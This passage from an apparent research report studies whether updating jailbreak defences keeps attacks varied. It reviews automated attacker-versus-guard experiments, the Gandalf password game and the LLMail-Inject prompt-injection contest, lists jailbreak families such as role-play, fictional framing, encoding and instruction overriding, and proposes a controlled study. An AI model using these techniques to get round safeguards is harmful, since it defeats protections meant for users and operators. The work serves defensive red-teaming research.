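Old attacks did not appear to come back into use. Attackers from a quarter of the way and halfway through training succeeded against the final guard 5.1 and 6.4 per cent of the time, respectively, less often than the final attackers. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, by contrast, old tricks kept returning.

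Pahwa and colleagues measured variety by how many of six attack families the attackers used. The families were role-play, fiction, encoding, translation, overriding instructions, and splitting a request into pieces. The four attackers used 5.4 families, compared with 3.1 when a single attacker faced a single guard, so the attacks narrowed only in the single-attacker setup.

But the attacks probably stayed varied for reasons other than the updates to the guards. The attackers had learned all six families from examples before the contest began, and a seventh would not have been counted. The researchers also selected for difference. In the software version of the experiment, attackers normally used 5.4 of six kinds of disguise. This fell to 3.2 when the researchers stopped both replacing the weakest models and rewarding difference, although the defenders were still updating. Rewards for novelty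 may similarly make human attackers' methods more varied.

### The same attacker against updated and frozen defenders

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It used two open-weight models to compare an attacker whose target kept updating with one whose target stayed frozen. In each round, the attacking model wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 forbidden requests and then trained on the results, with a reward only for success. The updating defender retrained after every second round on attacks that had worked.

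To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of another 26 requests, then used a standard language tool to calculate how far apart the attacks were in meaning. A score of 1 means the attacks were as spread out as the untrained attacker's.

| Attacker's training rounds | Spread, defender updated | Spread, defender frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

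Both attackers ended up repeating themselves, but the one facing a changing defender took longer. The spread of its attacks fell below 0.75 in round 16, six rounds later than the other's. The average spread was also higher with updates, at 0.93 against 0.68 without, when Tava compared only rounds in which 40 to 50 per cent of attacks worked. This comparison allows for the possibility that the attacker facing the frozen defender was learning faster, but it rests on very few rounds.

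This is some evidence that updates keep attacks varied for a while, and that the effect wears off. It is far from conclusive, because each version of the experiment ran only once. The two runs' scores already differed by 0.16 just before the first defender update, even though their settings had been the same until then. However, three earlier runs with an updating defender scored between 0.70 and 0.76 after 12 rounds, all well above the frozen version's 0.50.

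The updates were also weak. Each took about 12 small training steps, and late in the experiment 57 to 65 per cent of attacks still got past the updated defender. Attacks resembling earlier successes kept the same advantage whether or not the defender had just updated, so it's unclear why updating delayed the narrowing at all. A patch that blocked 99 per cent of the prompts the attacker used most might have a much larger effect. *Active Attacks* (2025) retrains the target after each round to push an automated attacker away from prompts that already work and towards unexplored weaknesses.

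Spread in meaning isn't the same as the number of families. The three earlier runs, which Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes in more detail, allow a rough count of families too. A program assigned every successful attack to one of seven families:

| Family | First three rounds (% of successes) | Last three rounds (% of successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 14.4 | 63.2 |
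| Asking for another format | 53.2 | 15.7 |
| Overriding instructions | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Role-play | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Disguised wording | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Claims of authority | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Effective number of families | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The last row applies this report's formula to Tava's percentages. The main change was that one family replaced another as the most common, while overall variety fell slightly. The attacker already used hypothetical framing in the first rounds, so it didn't have to invent that approach. These runs had no frozen defender for comparison, so the shift might have happened without any updates.

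The runs varied widely around the average. By the last round, one attacker got 79 per cent of its successes from hypothetical framing, while another's were spread over four attack families, each accounting for 17 to 32 per cent. In one run, the attacks became more evenly spread across families while the individual texts grew more alike.

### Public contests with changing defences

Contests with human players usefully complement automated ones because people can invent attacks that no one has listed. In Gandalf, a public game, players try to trick a model into revealing a password. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) used the game's data to show that adaptive defences are one of three useful strategies for defenders. This result is about how well defences work and doesn't show how players change their methods.

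LLMail-Inject is more relevant because its organisers strengthened the defences partway through. Contestants sent emails to a simulated AI assistant and tried to make it carry out instructions hidden in the text, a type of attack called prompt injection. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, report these figures:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 | 13 March to 17 April 2025 |
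| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| New participants | 621 | 218 |
| Separate challenges | 40 | 24 |

Between the phases, the organisers updated a classifier, rewrote the instructions for an AI judge, and removed special markers that attackers had used to make their text look like a new user message. They also added a blocklist that caught first-phase attacks and close paraphrases.

Submissions fell from about 6,500 a day to 2,500. Some of that drop is due to the smaller number of challenges, but daily submissions per challenge also fell by about a third. The stronger defences may have discouraged people, or the contest may have lost its novelty.

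The second phase still produced varied attacks. An AI model sorted the successful ones into 12 families, including false authority, social pressure and obfuscation. This list covers only the second phase, so we can't tell from it whether contestants switched families after the defences changed. The blocklist also complicates any comparison of wording. It stopped contestants from submitting anything close to an old attack, so the prompts would have changed even if everyone had stayed with the same family.

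The public data would support a better analysis. Each submission comes with its phase, team and time, and many are labelled as direct instruction, obfuscation or social engineering. If enough teams entered both phases, someone could calculate the effective number of attack families those teams used before and after the change. Limiting the analysis to those teams would keep newcomers from distorting the result, but it would still lack a comparison group that faced the old defences in March.

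### What a direct experiment would vary

A direct experiment could recruit people experienced in finding jailbreaks and randomly assign them to copies of the same model. Some copies would never receive a patch, and others would receive one every month, week or day. The researchers would fix the dates in advance, so that patches didn't arrive just when attacks were peaking. They could use the same patching method each time, such as the one Peng and colleagues tested, to make the patches comparable.

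The experiment should also vary what people learn from a failed attempt. Half the copies could notify users of every block, as Fable 5 does, and half could give a vague answer. If notices help people find new families of attack, they should help more on the copies with frequent patches, where more attempts fail.

The experiments also need to vary the rewards. One group could be paid for every forbidden answer, which makes it sensible to reuse an old trick, and another only for an attack family that nobody had submitted before. If patches increased invention only in the second group, a bounty programme would be a poor guide to how criminals behave. Participants in both groups should also be free to stop or to switch to a weaker, unpatched model for a smaller payment. Otherwise the experiment could not show whether patches make attackers give up or move to other models.

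Four cadences, two kinds of feedback and two kinds of reward make 16 groups. With ten people in each, working five hours a week for eight weeks, the experiment would take 160 people and 6,400 hours. It would need nearly four times the 1,700 hours of testing behind *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but far fewer people than entered LLMail-Inject. Raters who didn't know which group each attack came from would sort the attacks into families. The researchers could then report new families per 100 hours as well as the effective number.

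New families may be rare enough that even this is too small. If one group found six and another found three, the difference could easily be due to chance. Each cadence has four groups, so combining them might give 24 against 12, which would be harder to attribute to chance. But if the members of a group shared their discoveries, as people do on forums, their results would no longer be independent, and the totals would be weaker evidence of a difference.

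The existing studies each have some of these features:

| Study | Could attackers adapt after an update? | Comparison without updates? | How it measured variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | No | Yes, the original filter | It didn't |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Yes | Not for variety | Six fixed families |
| Tava | Yes | Yes, with one run | Mainly differences in meaning |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Yes | No | Twelve families, second phase only |

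None of these experiments compared several update cadences while also changing the feedback and the rewards. The researchers mostly had other aims, such as building a better guard or collecting attacks to test future defences. Automated attackers make such a comparison much cheaper, but they do what their training rewards and can't decide that a jailbreak isn't worth the effort.

A developer with a bounty programme could run part of the experiment on its own system by randomly choosing which jailbreaks to patch immediately and which to patch a week later. Leaving dangerous jailbreaks working for the extra week would be hard to defend. The delay would be easier to justify for jailbreaks that unlock only harmless requests, such as those Anthropic calls minor, but people may put less effort into replacing those.
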